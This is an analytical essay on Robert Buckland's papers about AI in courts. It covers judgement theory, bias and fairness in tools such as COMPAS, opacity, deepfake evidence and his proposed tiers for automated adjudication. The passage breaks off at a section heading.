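# Robert Buckland's paper "AI, Judges and Judgement" (Harvard Kennedy School, 2023)

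## How the paper came about and what it says judgement is

In November 2023 Sir Robert Buckland, a former Lord Chancellor of England and Wales, published *AI, Judges and Judgement*, a working paper on what judges do and what could go wrong if artificial intelligence (AI) helped or replaced them. It came out in a series of the Mossavar-Rahmani Center for Business and Government at Harvard Kennedy School, where Buckland was a Senior Fellow. He meant it as the first of two papers and kept his remedies for the second, which followed in May 2025.

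According to *M-RCBG Senior Fellow-Led Study Group*, Harvard Kennedy School's notice for a talk he gave in April 2023, Buckland joined the Bar in 1991 and practised for nearly twenty years, mainly in criminal law. In 2009 he became a part-time judge of the Crown Court, which tries the more serious criminal cases in England and Wales, typically with a jury. He entered Parliament in 2010 as member for South Swindon. From July 2019 to September 2021 he was Lord Chancellor, the minister who shares responsibility for the courts with the Lord Chief Justice, their most senior judge. The pandemic began during that term, and by his own account remote hearings rose from about 500 a week to more than 20,000.

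That experience shaped the project he took to Harvard. The school described it as a study of the "Covid Rush", AI, digital courts and their effect on international standards of justice, and listed the public policy professor Sharad Goel as supervisor. In a speech attached to his second paper, *Future for AI, Machine Learning and Assistive Technology in the Justice System* (2025), Buckland said he chose the topic in early 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Harvard's description fits that date, since it puts the pandemic first and does not mention chatbots. The finished paper has only one paragraph on remote hearings.

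Buckland first tried out the paper's ideas in public in March 2023, when he told the law school of the University of Worcester that lawyers should focus less on the technology and work out what they want to keep of human judgment, and why. He said that passing a sentence means applying law and official guidance, whereas deciding whether to believe a witness calls for a value judgement, and he could not see how an algorithm would be useful there. Buckland (2023) gave an adapted version to the Swindon Philosophical Society on 21 April, adding a broader worry that research into making AI more capable was outrunning research into alignment, by which he meant bringing AI into line with the human mind. He returns to this briefly in the paper, writing that courts must seek such an alignment before they make effective use of AI in judgments.

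In both lectures, Buckland said that AI in China already resolved millions of cases a year without a human decision. He left this claim out of the paper, where he writes that most, if not all, present uses of AI in judging are aids to a human judge. He does not explain the change.

In *Countries must act now over ethics of artificial intelligence*, an article for *The Times* of 29 June 2023, Buckland proposed five principles for states that use AI in their courts. One was that AI should never make the final decision on criminal liability, prison sentences or the care of children. Buckland proposes none of the five in the November paper, which is therefore more tentative than the article.

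The Harvard centre states on the cover of papers in this series that they have had no formal review and that it issues them to draw comment and start debate. This affects how far readers can rely on the paper. A referee might have caught two of the weak points discussed below, an out-of-date example and a muddled use of Kant.

### What AI might do in court

Buckland begins with court delays. The Crown Court ended 2022 with over 60,000 unfinished cases, which he calls a near-record, and he expects AI to reduce such backlogs while giving standardised outcomes faster and at lower cost. The Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* (2026) now gives the figure for the end of 2022 as 63,142, up from 38,341 three years earlier. The backlog has continued to grow, reaching 80,829 on 30 June 2026. The court still receives more cases than it completes, with 120,693 received and 114,490 completed in 2025.

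Automating minor cases would do little directly to reduce the Crown Court backlog, though. England and Wales already use digital processes for guilty pleas, straightforward traffic offences and civil money claims, and Buckland asks whether every such case needs a fully qualified judge. He suggests that a properly trained court clerk or a sophisticated algorithm could potentially deal with "the thousands of formulaic matters". But minor traffic cases stay in the magistrates' courts, the lower tier of the criminal system, and money claims go to the civil courts, while the backlog consists of serious cases, many of them waiting for a jury. Buckland did not offer ideas for the Crown Court itself, such as software to help sift digital evidence, until 2025.

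"Thousands" is also far too low an estimate of the routine work. The magistrates' courts had 373,084 open cases at the end of September 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2025). Half came under the Single Justice Procedure, in which one magistrate, with a legal adviser, decides a minor charge from the documents alone. If AI soon has a large role in deciding English criminal cases, it will most likely be under this procedure.

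Buckland separates three uses of AI in court. The first is administration, such as sending messages between staff, allocating cases and resources, and removing names from published decisions. He recognises that even administration can affect a case, because the choice of judge may influence the outcome, but he sets it aside to focus on the other two uses. The second is as a judicial aid, which informs a decision that a human judge still makes. American courts, for example, use COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, in decisions on bail, sentence or parole. The third is automated adjudication, in which an AI system decides the case without a human judge.

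Buckland's only example of automated adjudication is from Estonia, where he says the Ministry of Justice is exploring "robot judges" for small claims of less than €7,000. His source is a March 2019 article in *Wired*. The ministry had called that article misleading 21 months before his paper came out, in *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), and denied that the Estonian public sector had ever had such a project "or even an ambition" for one. Officials instead hoped to automate the order for payment, a procedure with few steps that one department of one courthouse handles and that makes up around half of all civil cases. They were also using machine learning to transcribe hearings and anonymise decisions.

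Estonia has since moved some way in the direction Buckland describes. According to the AI Justice Atlas' *Estonia* (2026), an Oxford survey, the country now has a semi-automated procedure for claims of up to €8,000, in which a computer issues orders based on the information the parties supply. This procedure automates court decisions, but it is not a robot judge that hears two sides and weighs their evidence.

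The mistake matters more than a stray example would because, in the next sentence, Buckland writes that the development and deployment of AI judges is "probably inevitable", and he gives no separate argument for it. One could argue for it from cost and delay, and from the public's habit of letting websites settle small disputes, which he had mentioned in his lectures.

### Buckland's account of judgement

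Buckland begins with the biblical story of two women who each claim the same child. King Solomon proposes to cut the child in two. One woman agrees, but the other begs him to give the child to her rival, and Solomon recognises her as the mother. Buckland reads this as a finding about credibility, which Solomon could make because he and the women shared an understanding of basic human emotions. What law there was came from the king's own experience. The story shows well how much a judge can learn from the way a person reacts. But it gives too flattering a picture of judges at trial, because the reader knows that Solomon got it right, whereas a Crown Court judge who believes the wrong witness may never find out.

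Buckland next draws on his own training as a part-time judge. At the end of the course, Lord Judge, then Lord Chief Justice, told the class not to lose sight of their humanity. Buckland takes this to mean that a judge's discretion draws on experience of life as well as on legal training. In one of the best passages in the paper, he describes judging as a lonely job in which the judge looks after the jury's welfare, explains the law to it, and makes many small decisions that keep a trial running well. This description doesn't depend on a theory of judgement, and a machine that produced correct verdicts would leave most of this work undone.

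Buckland then divides judgement into two kinds. Determinative judgement applies a settled rule to facts and reaches a defined outcome. Reflective judgement deals with a particular situation that no rule settles, such as a conflict of loyalties. He writes that reflective judgement should not aim for uniformity, and that people may reach different answers so long as they stay within an ethical framework. He does not say how much difference a court can tolerate, and he later counts wide disparities between judges as a fault of the present system.

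Buckland uses this division to match kinds of judgement to kinds of AI. He thinks discriminative AI, which sorts inputs into categories, could handle determinative judgement well. His example is a spam filter, which learns to tell wanted from unwanted email.

Machine learning fits determinative judgement less well than it seems to. The makers of a spam filter train it on many messages that people have already labelled, and it learns which features tend to go with which label without being given a rule for what counts as spam. Determinative judgement, as Buckland defines it, starts from a rule that everyone can read. To find that a car doing 48 miles an hour broke a limit of 30, a computer needs only to compare two numbers, with no training on past cases. A system trained on old verdicts would instead predict what courts usually do, including their errors, which would introduce one of the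 biases he later describes. Buckland seems to have noticed the difficulty. At a panel discussion three months after the paper, recorded in the Inner Temple's *The Social Context of the Law* (2024), he recommended decision trees for this kind of work, which are fixed sequences of questions that follow the sentencing guidelines and need no data set.

Buckland is most interested in generative AI, which produces new text or images resembling the material it learned from, and in how it might affect "practical judgement". He asks how such models might align with the role of a judge or even redefine it, but then changes the subject and never answers. Part of the trouble is that he uses "practical" in a different sense each time.

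| Where | Applying a rule | The more human kind |
|---|---|---|
| Worcester lecture, March 2023 | determinative | practical, or a value judgement |
| *Times* article, June 2023 | practical | reflective |
| The paper, November 2023 | determinative | reflective |
| Inner Temple panel, February 2024 | practical | reflective |

The paper defines practical judgement as putting a principle into action, as when someone decides whether to tell a truth that will hurt. That sounds closer to the Worcester sense than to the one in *The Times*. If so, the open question is whether a machine that is good at producing plausible judgments can also make the moral choices behind them, which is hard to answer. If "practical" means following the guidelines, the question is much easier, and a decision tree may be enough.

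In a later lecture at the Inner Temple, *The Future of AI in the Justice System*, Buckland summarised the 2023 paper as holding that AI may handle determinative judgement but "struggles profoundly" with reflective judgement. He also recalled concluding that AI should assist judges and not replace them. The paper's conclusion does not state this principle. It lists the topics he has covered and promises a second paper.

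### Kant, and a driver on the way to hospital

Buckland bases his division on Immanuel Kant, and his notes cite only one of Kant's works, the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). That book contains two of the distinctions he uses, between pure and empirical knowledge and between analytic and synthetic judgements. The third, between determining and reflecting judgement, is the one he needs, and it comes from a later book, the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* and Hannah Ginsborg's essay *Thinking the particular as contained under the universal* (2006) both place it there, and Ginsborg quotes Kant's definitions. Judgement is determining when we already have the rule and apply it to the case, and reflecting when we have only the case and must look for the rule.

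The wrong reference matters because the three distinctions are different, though Buckland treats them as equivalent by linking them with "therefore" and "in other words". For Kant, a judgement is analytic if it only spells out what a concept already contains, as in "all bachelors are unmarried". Buckland describes analytic judgement as resting on hard facts, with nothing to add. But "the defendant drove at 48" is a hard fact and a synthetic judgement, because the concept of a defendant does not contain the speed. Statutes are not pure knowledge in Kant's sense either, because people learn what is in them by reading them.

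In Kant, reflecting judgement also aims to find something general, which it does not in Buckland. A common-law judge who meets a case without precedent and states a principle that later courts follow comes nearer to Kant's sense than a person torn between two loyalties. Solomon also fits in a way, because he had no rule for the case and found one, that a mother would rather lose her child than see it die. In fairness to Buckland, specialists also disagree about the distinction between determining and reflecting judgement. Dunn (2021) writes in *Subsuming 'determining' under 'reflecting'* that it is not well understood in the literature.

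A lawyer can drop Kant and still distinguish between cases where the rule gives the answer and cases where it does not, but this distinction may not sort real cases. On the camera evidence, the case of the driver doing 48 in a 30 zone is as formulaic as any. But suppose the driver sends a letter explaining that his wife had stopped breathing and the hospital was half a mile away. The charge and the camera reading have not changed, but few people would want software as simple as a spam filter to decide what happens next. So a case cannot be classed as "determinative" from the start, because somebody has to use judgement to read the letter and see that it matters.

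Kant makes much the same point in the book that Buckland does cite. He defines judgement there as the ability to tell whether something falls under a rule, and argues that no further rule can supply this ability, since applying that rule would also take judgement. He remarks that a judge may know the law thoroughly and still make mistakes in applying it.

In the second paper, Buckland himself imagines a similar case, in which a Mr Johnson faces an automatic driving ban for drink-driving and pleads that he was rushing his dangerously ill wife to a very nearby hospital. English law calls such a plea "special reasons". The rule for the exception is settled, but a court must still decide whether these facts are serious enough to meet it. The court is following a rule and making a human assessment at once, which the two-part scheme does not allow for. Sentencing raises the same problem on a larger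 scale. Buckland treats it as rule-bound in the Worcester lecture and at the Inner Temple, yet in *The Times* he lists prison sentences among the things AI must not decide. These positions are consistent only if software takes the judge through the guidelines and the judge then chooses the sentence, which is roughly what he told the Inner Temple panel.

In Mr Johnson's case, Buckland proposes that words such as "emergency" or "hospital" should prompt the system to pass the case to a human. The machine would still decide first whether a case is ordinary. A keyword list would flag a hospital porter who was late for a shift but miss a driver who wrote only that his wife had gone blue. A system that interpreted the text better would make fewer such errors, but it would be doing some of the work that Buckland reserves for people.

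Human decision-makers miss these letters too. Buckland reports a complaint by Lord Thomas, a former Lord Chief Justice, that prosecutors in the Single Justice Procedure routinely failed to read defendants' letters of mitigation. Buckland himself criticises magistrates for not reading relevant documents. For the routine cases he has in mind, an algorithm should be compared with one magistrate working through a pile of forms.

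## The risks the paper identifies: bias, opacity and faked evidence

### The case against human judges

Before turning to the risks of AI, Buckland concedes to its supporters that human judges are inconsistent. He cites research suggesting that the weather, the results of local sports teams and a defendant's mugshot can affect a ruling. His best-known example is the "hungry judge" effect, the idea that judges are stricter before a meal than after it.

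The idea comes from a study of Israeli parole hearings that Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso published in 2011. They analysed 1,112 decisions that eight judges made on fifty days. A morning snack and a lunch break split each day into three sessions. Prisoners heard at the start of a session got a favourable decision about 65% of the time. The rate fell almost to zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the break. The researchers suggested that tired judges make the easier choice of leaving the prisoner in prison.

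Buckland doesn't mention the criticism of this study, though there was plenty by 2023. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people who worked on the hearings and concluded that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last, and they were less likely to get parole anyway. The psychologist Daniel Lakens argued in *Impossibly hungry judges*, an essay in Nautilus, that the drop was too large for a psychological mechanism to cause.

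Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that a judge who never tires could produce much the same pattern. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. He simulated a judge who takes a break rather than start a case that looks too long for the time left. With five minutes to go, 46% of the unfavourable cases would fit, but only 12% of the favourable ones. The last cases before a break are therefore mostly refusals, and the next session tends to start with a long favourable case. The original researchers had left out the last 5% of cases in each session, and when Glöckner did the same in his simulation, the drop in favourable rulings became steeper.

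Chatziathanasiou (2022) reviewed these objections in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, eighteen months before Buckland's paper, and argued that lawyers should stop using the hungry-judge finding to promote AI. He worried that weak evidence makes the courts look worse than they are and so damages trust in them.

In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), who include two of the three original authors, found a smaller effect in new data from the same setting. Across 804 rulings, the chance of parole fell from about 60% to about 30% as a session went on. The pattern held when they accounted for whether the prisoner had a lawyer, and they found little sign that judges' time management was the main cause. Even if they are right, the effect is a weak argument for AI because, as they point out, a court could make its judges take breaks.

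Buckland's asylum figures are harder to explain away. One American judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another granted it to 88%. Software would at least treat the same file the same way every time. But if developers trained it on those two judges' decisions, it would learn its standard from a record in which at least one judge was probably wrong most of the time.

### Four sources of bias

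Buckland argues that AI would bring its own biases into court, and that these could be harder to detect and more harmful than human ones. He traces them to data, code, deliberate misuse, and the ways judges and machines affect each other.

Buckland illustrates the problem of biased data with a hypothetical tool for deciding asylum claims. In his example, judges have been refusing Chadians who deserved asylum. Developers train the tool on those past cases, each labelled with its outcome, and it learns that coming from Chad counts against an applicant. It then refuses more Chadians, and the developers add those refusals to the data for the next version. Deleting nationality from the files may not help, because other details, such as first language, can indicate it. Buckland thinks vetting the data by hand would cost too much on a large scale, and that the people doing it would introduce their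 own prejudices.

Buckland's second objection to such tools is that a court should decide on facts about the individual, not on how similar people have behaved. This objection is more basic than the first because it would apply even if the data were perfect.

Buckland also claims that AI judging would freeze the common law, the part of English law that judges develop case by case, because the systems are trained on past cases. His example is *Mouse's Case* (1608), in which a court excused a man who had thrown another passenger's property off a barge to save lives in a storm. A system trained on the cases of 1607 would have had little precedent for excusing him. The worry is sound for a legal system that automates its appeal courts, but nobody in Buckland's account proposes that, and speeding cases hardly ever make new law. In 2025 he suggested a more plausible version, in which people may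 take their contract disputes to cheap private services that use AI, leaving judges with too few cases to develop the law.

Code can introduce bias because programmers have to settle questions that the law leaves open. Buckland cites an experiment in which programmers automated the enforcement of a speed limit, and their programs issued very different numbers of tickets from the same data. He calls the experiment Australian, but it was American. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) places two of the experiment's four authors at West Point, the US military academy. The researchers gave 52 programmers the speed readings from a car on an hour-long commute, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog.

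One difficulty was how to count offences. A roadside camera catches a driver once, but a sensor in the car takes readings continuously. If a driver does 48 in a 30 zone for ten minutes and the sensor takes a reading every second, the program has 600 readings over the limit, and the programmer must decide whether they amount to one offence or 600. The statute may not specify which, because its drafters had a police officer in mind.

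Buckland's real-life example is Robodebt, an Australian government scheme for recovering overpaid benefits. It compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their tax records, and assumed they had earned the same amount all year. If a woman earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, lost her job, and claimed benefits in the second half, the scheme would spread her earnings over all 26 fortnights and treat her as having earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight while she was claiming. She would then receive a debt notice and have to prove that she owed nothing.

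Robodebt is a good example of how far a bad assumption can spread once a computer applies it to everyone. It is a weaker example of programmers misreading the law, because officials chose income averaging as a policy. It also involved neither a court nor machine learning.

Buckland's example of deliberate misuse is North Macedonia, which in 2010 introduced software to allocate cases to judges at random so that the government could not steer them to friendly judges. A court president was later found guilty of bypassing the system by assigning politically important cases by hand, and judges close to the governing party received cases against senior officials. Buckland admits that the software was not AI, but he fears that a state could do something similar with an AI judge by changing the code, and that the result would look impartial. In North Macedonia, however, the manual override made the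 abuse possible, which is a problem for anyone who relies on human control as the main safeguard, as Buckland largely does in his second paper.

He also expects companies to exploit court algorithms. A firm rich enough to build a copy of the system could test versions of its argument until one won.

Buckland's last heading, the interaction between judges and machines, includes forum shopping, which means choosing the court most likely to favour you. Companies such as Lex Machina and Solomonic already sell analysis of how particular courts and judges tend to rule. This is a real problem, but it depends on human judges differing from one another. If every court used the same AI judge, litigants would gain less by choosing between courts.

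Undue deference is the more serious risk because, by Buckland's account, nearly all AI in judging today advises a human judge. The tool is useless if the judge always ignores its advice, but a judge who always follows it has in effect handed over the decision. Buckland gives this risk only a short paragraph, and he poses it as a question to be studied before courts go further.

### COMPAS and two kinds of fairness

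Buckland presents COMPAS, the American risk-scoring tool, as a clear case of biased data. His evidence is a 2016 analysis by ProPublica, a US news organisation, which compared the scores of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later records. Among people who did not reoffend, 44.9% of Black defendants had received a higher-risk score, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 47.7% of white defendants had received a lower-risk score, compared with 28.0% of Black defendants.

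Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. It argued that a score is fair if it means the same thing for everyone, and Black and white defendants with the same score did reoffend at similar rates. Both sides could be right about the numbers, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 100 people. In each group, 60% of the people it labels "high risk" reoffend, as do 20% of those it labels "low risk". The groups differ only in how many people reoffend.

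| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Labelled high risk | 75 | 25 |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 45 of 75 (60%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| Low-risk people who reoffend | 5 of 25 (20%) | 15 of 75 (20%) |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly labelled high risk | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Reoffenders wrongly labelled low risk | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

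The labels mean the same in both groups, as Northpointe wanted. Yet among people who will never reoffend, those in group A are about four times as likely to be labelled high-risk as those in group B, which is what ProPublica objected to. The developers could even out these errors only by letting the labels mean something different in each group. They would face the same choice with any tool that makes mistakes if the groups reoffend at different rates.

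Buckland acknowledges this trade-off later in the paper, where he writes that the makers of COMPAS preferred to treat people with the same score alike, and that the case for equal error rates is just as strong. He also cites work by Crystal Yang and Will Dobbie on statistical corrections that partly preserve both kinds of fairness. But he does not seem to notice that the trade-off weakens his earlier point. In the example above, the error rates differed widely even though nobody had skewed the data, so ProPublica's figures alone cannot show that the data behind COMPAS were biased.

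The data may well still be biased. Courts and police record arrests and convictions, but they never learn of many offences. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, part of the difference in recorded reoffending is a difference in policing. Neither ProPublica's test nor Northpointe's would reveal this, because both use these records to determine who reoffended.

### Opacity

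A defendant who suspects bias needs to find out how the system reached its result. Buckland describes three obstacles that can prevent this, drawn from the work of the researcher Jenna Burrell. A company or government may keep the system's workings secret. The people affected, including judges, may lack the skills to understand them. Or the system may work so differently from human reasoning that even experts cannot follow it.

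In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin man whom COMPAS had rated as high risk appealed his six-year sentence. He objected that the judge had considered a score whose method nobody in court could examine, because Northpointe treated it as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal, partly on the condition that such scores must not be the deciding factor in a sentence. It also required written warnings about the tool's limits to accompany the scores. These may not achieve much, as Chatziathanasiou reports that researchers have found such warnings have very little effect on over-reliance.

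Northpointe could have removed the obstacle in *Loomis* by publishing its method. Buckland finds the argument for open-source software in courts compelling, but worries that the most capable suppliers might then refuse the work. Even if suppliers published their methods in full, most defendants would need an expert to interpret them, much as they now need a lawyer to interpret a statute.

Publication helps even less with neural networks, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. Even if a company released every number inside one, a defendant could not work out from them why it had recommended prison. Buckland describes partial solutions such as LIME, a method that makes small changes to the details of a case and records how the output changes. This gives a rough idea of which details mattered. He warns that LIME can give inconsistent results, and that developers often gain accuracy by building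 models that are harder to explain.

Buckland quotes a House of Lords committee that wanted "a full and satisfactory explanation" from any AI with a substantial impact on someone's life. Researchers have made progress since 2023, but in late 2026 they cannot yet fully explain how a large neural network reaches its answers, so these networks still cannot meet that standard. A court would need a reliable explanation before it let a prison sentence depend on a network's answer.

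Buckland accepts that human judges, too, "can be black boxes", since it may be unclear, for instance, why a judge preferred one idea of fairness to another. But he argues that the harm is limited because judges work in public and people can appeal their decisions.

This is a good answer for a Crown Court trial, but it is much less convincing for the Single Justice Procedure, the most likely candidate for automation, because the magistrate need not sit in open court. Appeals are also a poor way to expose patterns. A prisoner refused parole just before lunch sees only one refusal, and researchers needed hundreds of files to suggest that the time of day affected such decisions.

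A state could publish an AI system's decisions and let people appeal to a human, so publicity and appeal are not unique to human judges either. It could also rerun a case with only the defendant's nationality changed, which is impossible with a judge. Buckland's answer is therefore an argument about how a state should set up its courts. It counts against a secret system like COMPAS, but it does not show that a human must make every decision.

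### Faked evidence

Deepfakes are images, videos or recordings made or altered with AI to seem genuine. They would be a problem for the courts even if no judge ever used AI. Buckland warns that courts may accept fake evidence and may also stop trusting real evidence.

He illustrates the first with a British custody case from 2019. A mother produced a recording in which the father seemed to threaten her. Experts examined the file's metadata, which records how and when a file was made, and found that she had doctored the recording using ordinary software and online tutorials. In 2023 Buckland calls this a "cheapfake", a fairly crude edit. In 2025 he describes the same recording as the work of "deepfake technology trained to falsify voices". If the earlier description is right, the case shows that parents could fake evidence without AI, and that courts already needed a way to deal with it.

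The second danger is the "liar's dividend", a term Buckland takes from the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron. As people learn how easy it is to fake a video, a guilty person finds it easier to dismiss a real one. Joshua Doolin tried this in *United States v. Doolin*, at his trial for his part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He argued that the court should exclude publicly available footage of the riot because nobody could show where it had been since it was filmed. The prosecutors replied that the circumstances gave good reason to think the footage genuine, and that his doubts affected how much weight it deserved, not whether the court could admit it. Doolin failed, and the court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

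Both attempts failed, but this is only mildly reassuring, because a fake that fooled the judge would not have appeared in Buckland's paper. We can therefore learn little from the two cases about how often courts accept fakes.

His second paper adds a case in which the authorities made the mistake. In 2021 police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of faking a video of her daughter's cheerleading rivals vaping. Forensic experts for the defence concluded that the video was probably genuine, and prosecutors dropped the allegation, but by then it had ruined her reputation.

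Buckland left his remedies for deepfakes to that second paper. There he considers a proposal by the law professor Rebecca Delfino to invest in detection technology and to let judges, instead of juries, decide whether evidence is authentic. He doubts that it would work, because detection tools are expensive and the technology for making fakes keeps overtaking them. He suggests two approaches that do not depend on anyone spotting a fake.

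One option is to make it a crime to use harmful fakes in court, with lawyers responsible for checking that their clients' evidence is authentic. This would discourage careless lawyers. However, lawyers are no better equipped than judges to recognise a good fake, and the rule would not cover people who represent themselves, as many parents do in custody cases.

The other is to record the history of each piece of evidence on a blockchain, a shared digital log that is very hard to alter afterwards. This would suit police footage, which officers could register as soon as they recorded it. The log can show that nobody has changed a file since its registration, but not that the file was genuine to begin with. The mother in the custody case could have registered her recording after doctoring it. The log also would not have settled the argument in *Doolin*, where the footage came from the internet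 and had no such history.

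## The recommendations that followed in 2025

Buckland ended the first paper by promising that the next would set out a way for courts to use AI while keeping the public's trust. The second paper came out in May 2025, and he summarised both in a lecture on 8 October 2025 at the Inner Temple, one of the four societies to which English barristers belong (Inner Temple, *Reader's Lecture Night*, 2025). In the lecture, he attributed to the first paper the principle that AI should assist judges and not replace them. The second paper departs from that principle, because in it he would let software decide some cases on its own.

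### What had changed since 2023

Buckland wrote the second paper on the assumption that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, will exist within a decade. He therefore thinks it a mistake to plan the courts around the flaws of current chatbots, such as inventing facts and cases. He describes a New York law firm whose brief to a federal court cited more than half a dozen cases that ChatGPT had made up. He also reports a Stanford study which found that specialist legal research tools invented things about 18% of the time, even though they look up real documents before they answer.

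It is reasonable to expect such errors to become rarer, but Buckland's recommendations depend little on that assumption. He asks whether courts should take small steps, such as automated decision trees, or make "a great leap forward". Small steps could leave courts permanently behind the rest of society, but the way governments buy technology would make a leap hard. The pilot he then recommends is a small step, limited to low-stakes, high-volume cases in a few places, with human oversight at every stage. His safeguards also suit a fairly weak machine, since one with general intelligence could recognise an unusual case without relying on the word "hospital".

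### Two warnings from older systems

Buckland bases his warnings on systems the English courts have already used. One is the Single Justice Procedure for minor charges. The prosecutor posts a notice to the defendant, who has 21 days to reply. A single magistrate handles the case if the defendant pleads guilty or doesn't reply, while a not guilty plea normally leads to a hearing. Buckland counts 3,102,392 cases between April 2019 and September 2023, or nearly 700,000 a year.

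He also cites an investigation by the *Evening Standard*, a London newspaper, which found that prosecutors had used the procedure against a pensioner with Alzheimer's over £3.34 owed to the vehicle licensing agency. A victim of domestic abuse was fined because her controlling former boyfriend had not insured the car.

Buckland blames these injustices more on the people who run the system than on the system itself. Software handles only part of the paperwork and a magistrate still decides every case, so the injustices are evidence about hurried people. That evidence could support automation, since a computer would at least process every letter, but it could equally support slowing down, as Lord Thomas recommended. Buckland seems to accept both arguments. He warns that speed leaves people less chance to step in and lets errors multiply, yet he also asks whether courts could automate sentencing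 in these cases.

The other warning is Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software. Bugs in it produced false records, and courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, of theft, fraud or false accounting. The Post Office insisted the software worked. Parliament quashed the convictions in 2024. Buckland asks why no suitable expert had examined the system, and criticises the courts for accepting computer evidence for years without further checks. He calls the general mistake "devolve and forget", meaning that an institution hands work to a machine and stops supervising it.

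Horizon is the better warning, but it also counts against Buckland's main remedy. Human courts made all those convictions, with rights of appeal, yet the Post Office failed to disclose the software's faults and the courts failed to test it. Putting a human in the process is therefore not enough unless that person has the means and time to find the machine's errors.

### Six rules

Buckland proposes six rules for deciding which cases suit AI and how courts should supervise it. "Algorithmic humility" means that a system must detect when a case falls outside its competence and pass it to a person, as in the case of Mr Johnson and his sick wife. "Opt-in consent" means that, at first, defendants should choose freely between a human and an AI process, knowing the benefits and limits of each.

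Buckland also wants to use the opt-in period to compare AI decisions with human ones and improve the software. The comparison would be misleading because people with simple cases would probably choose the quicker AI route, while people with something to explain would ask for a human. If the AI cases then led to fewer appeals, it would be unclear whether the software was good or the cases were easy. A fairer test would give human judges the same files without showing them the software's answers.

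"Contextual sensitivity" is the most original rule. If speeding tickets suddenly rise at one spot, the system should alert someone that a camera may be faulty or a sign badly placed. A magistrate who sees a few of those tickets among hundreds of others is unlikely to notice the rise. Such alerts would be useful even if humans kept deciding every case, and they carry much less risk than automated adjudication.

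The remaining rules concern supervision. "Continuous human oversight" requires audits, appeals to human judges, and human review of a random sample of cases, including those where nobody has complained. The random sample matters because many people with good grounds for appeal never appeal. "Ethical transparency" requires explanations in plain language. "Adaptive learning" allows the system to improve from feedback, but a panel of legal experts must test and approve any significant change first.

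### Four tiers and a parking fine

Buckland sorts cases into four tiers according to how much the software may do.

| Tier | Who decides | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A human | Serious crime, constitutional challenges, cases involving children or people with mental health problems |
| 1 | A human, helped by AI research and analysis | Moderate criminal offences, larger civil claims, employment disputes |
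| 2 | AI, with human oversight | Minor traffic cases, small claims |
| 3 | AI alone | Uncontested parking fines, automatic statutory penalties |

If a driver receives a £60 parking fine and does not dispute it, the case belongs in Tier 3, where software processes it and sends her a notice explaining her right to a human review. If she objects that the signs were unclear, especially for people with poor eyesight, the case moves to Tier 2. Software would normally decide it there, but her complaint raises a question of discrimination, so the system should flag it for a person. If many other drivers have contested fines on the same street, the system should report that too. If her letter suggests that she is mentally ill, the system should send the case straight to Tier 0.

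The last step applies the most expensive kind of justice to a £60 fine, which is affordable if it happens rarely. People who write nothing are a harder problem. If a driver with dementia leaves the envelope unopened, the software has no text to act on. Buckland does not explain whether a fine counts as "uncontested" when the driver does not reply. If it does, as it in effect does under the Single Justice Procedure, some of the most vulnerable people would stay in the tier with the least human attention.

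He is also unclear about whether lawyers or software would sort the cases. He describes the first stage as an evaluation by trained legal professionals using AI tools, but in his examples the software moves the cases. The difference affects the savings, because reading the file is most of the work in a minor case, and a lawyer who has read it to sort the case could decide it in little more time.

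Tier 3 resembles arrangements that already exist. A driver who pays a council's parking penalty does not go to court. As Lord Chancellor, Buckland put a similar scheme for some minor crimes before Parliament. UK Parliament's *Judicial Review and Courts Bill* (2021) opens with his statement that the bill was compatible with human rights law, and its third clause provided for automatic online convictions. Fair Trials (2022), a campaign group, explained in a briefing that certain offences that cannot lead to prison would be handled entirely online, without any court involvement. The clause became section 3 of the *Judicial Review and Courts Act* (2022) and took effect on 7 November 2023, the same month as the first paper. Buckland does not cite the Act in the second paper. The scheme needs no AI, because an ordinary website can attach a fixed penalty to a guilty plea.

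The arguments over that bill apply directly to his opt-in rule. Transform Justice's *Briefing on the criminal justice aspects of the Judicial Review Courts Bill* (2021) questions whether defendants would have the information or legal understanding to make an informed choice to give up a public hearing. The charity also argued, based on evidence from the Single Justice Procedure, that few defendants would take part effectively online. Buckland's answer is to give people clear information, which would help those who read it.

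### His replies to two objections

Buckland expects critics to complain of two-tier justice, with real judges for serious cases and machines for minor ones. He replies that human oversight at every level and easy appeals prevent this, and that judges freed from routine work could give complex cases more thought. The second argument is strong if automation really saves time. The first depends on people actually appealing, and if few do, the safeguard does little. But Buckland warned in his 2023 paper that if the public distrusts automated courts, more people will appeal to a human judge, which will use up much of the time saved.

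The other objection is that software trained on past cases will inherit their bias. Buckland replies that his tiers give people several chances to catch it, that independent experts would audit the decisions, and that the systems would be open source, so a diverse community could keep examining them. But later in the paper he redefines "open source" to mean that an expert commission would have access to the models and data, while the public and law firms would not have full access. He also expects courts to adapt commercial models such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude instead of building their own. The commission, rather than a diverse community, would then be examining products whose makers treat much of their design as a trade secret, even though Northpointe's secrecy about COMPAS was one of his main complaints in 2023.

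### Explaining decisions without giving the game away

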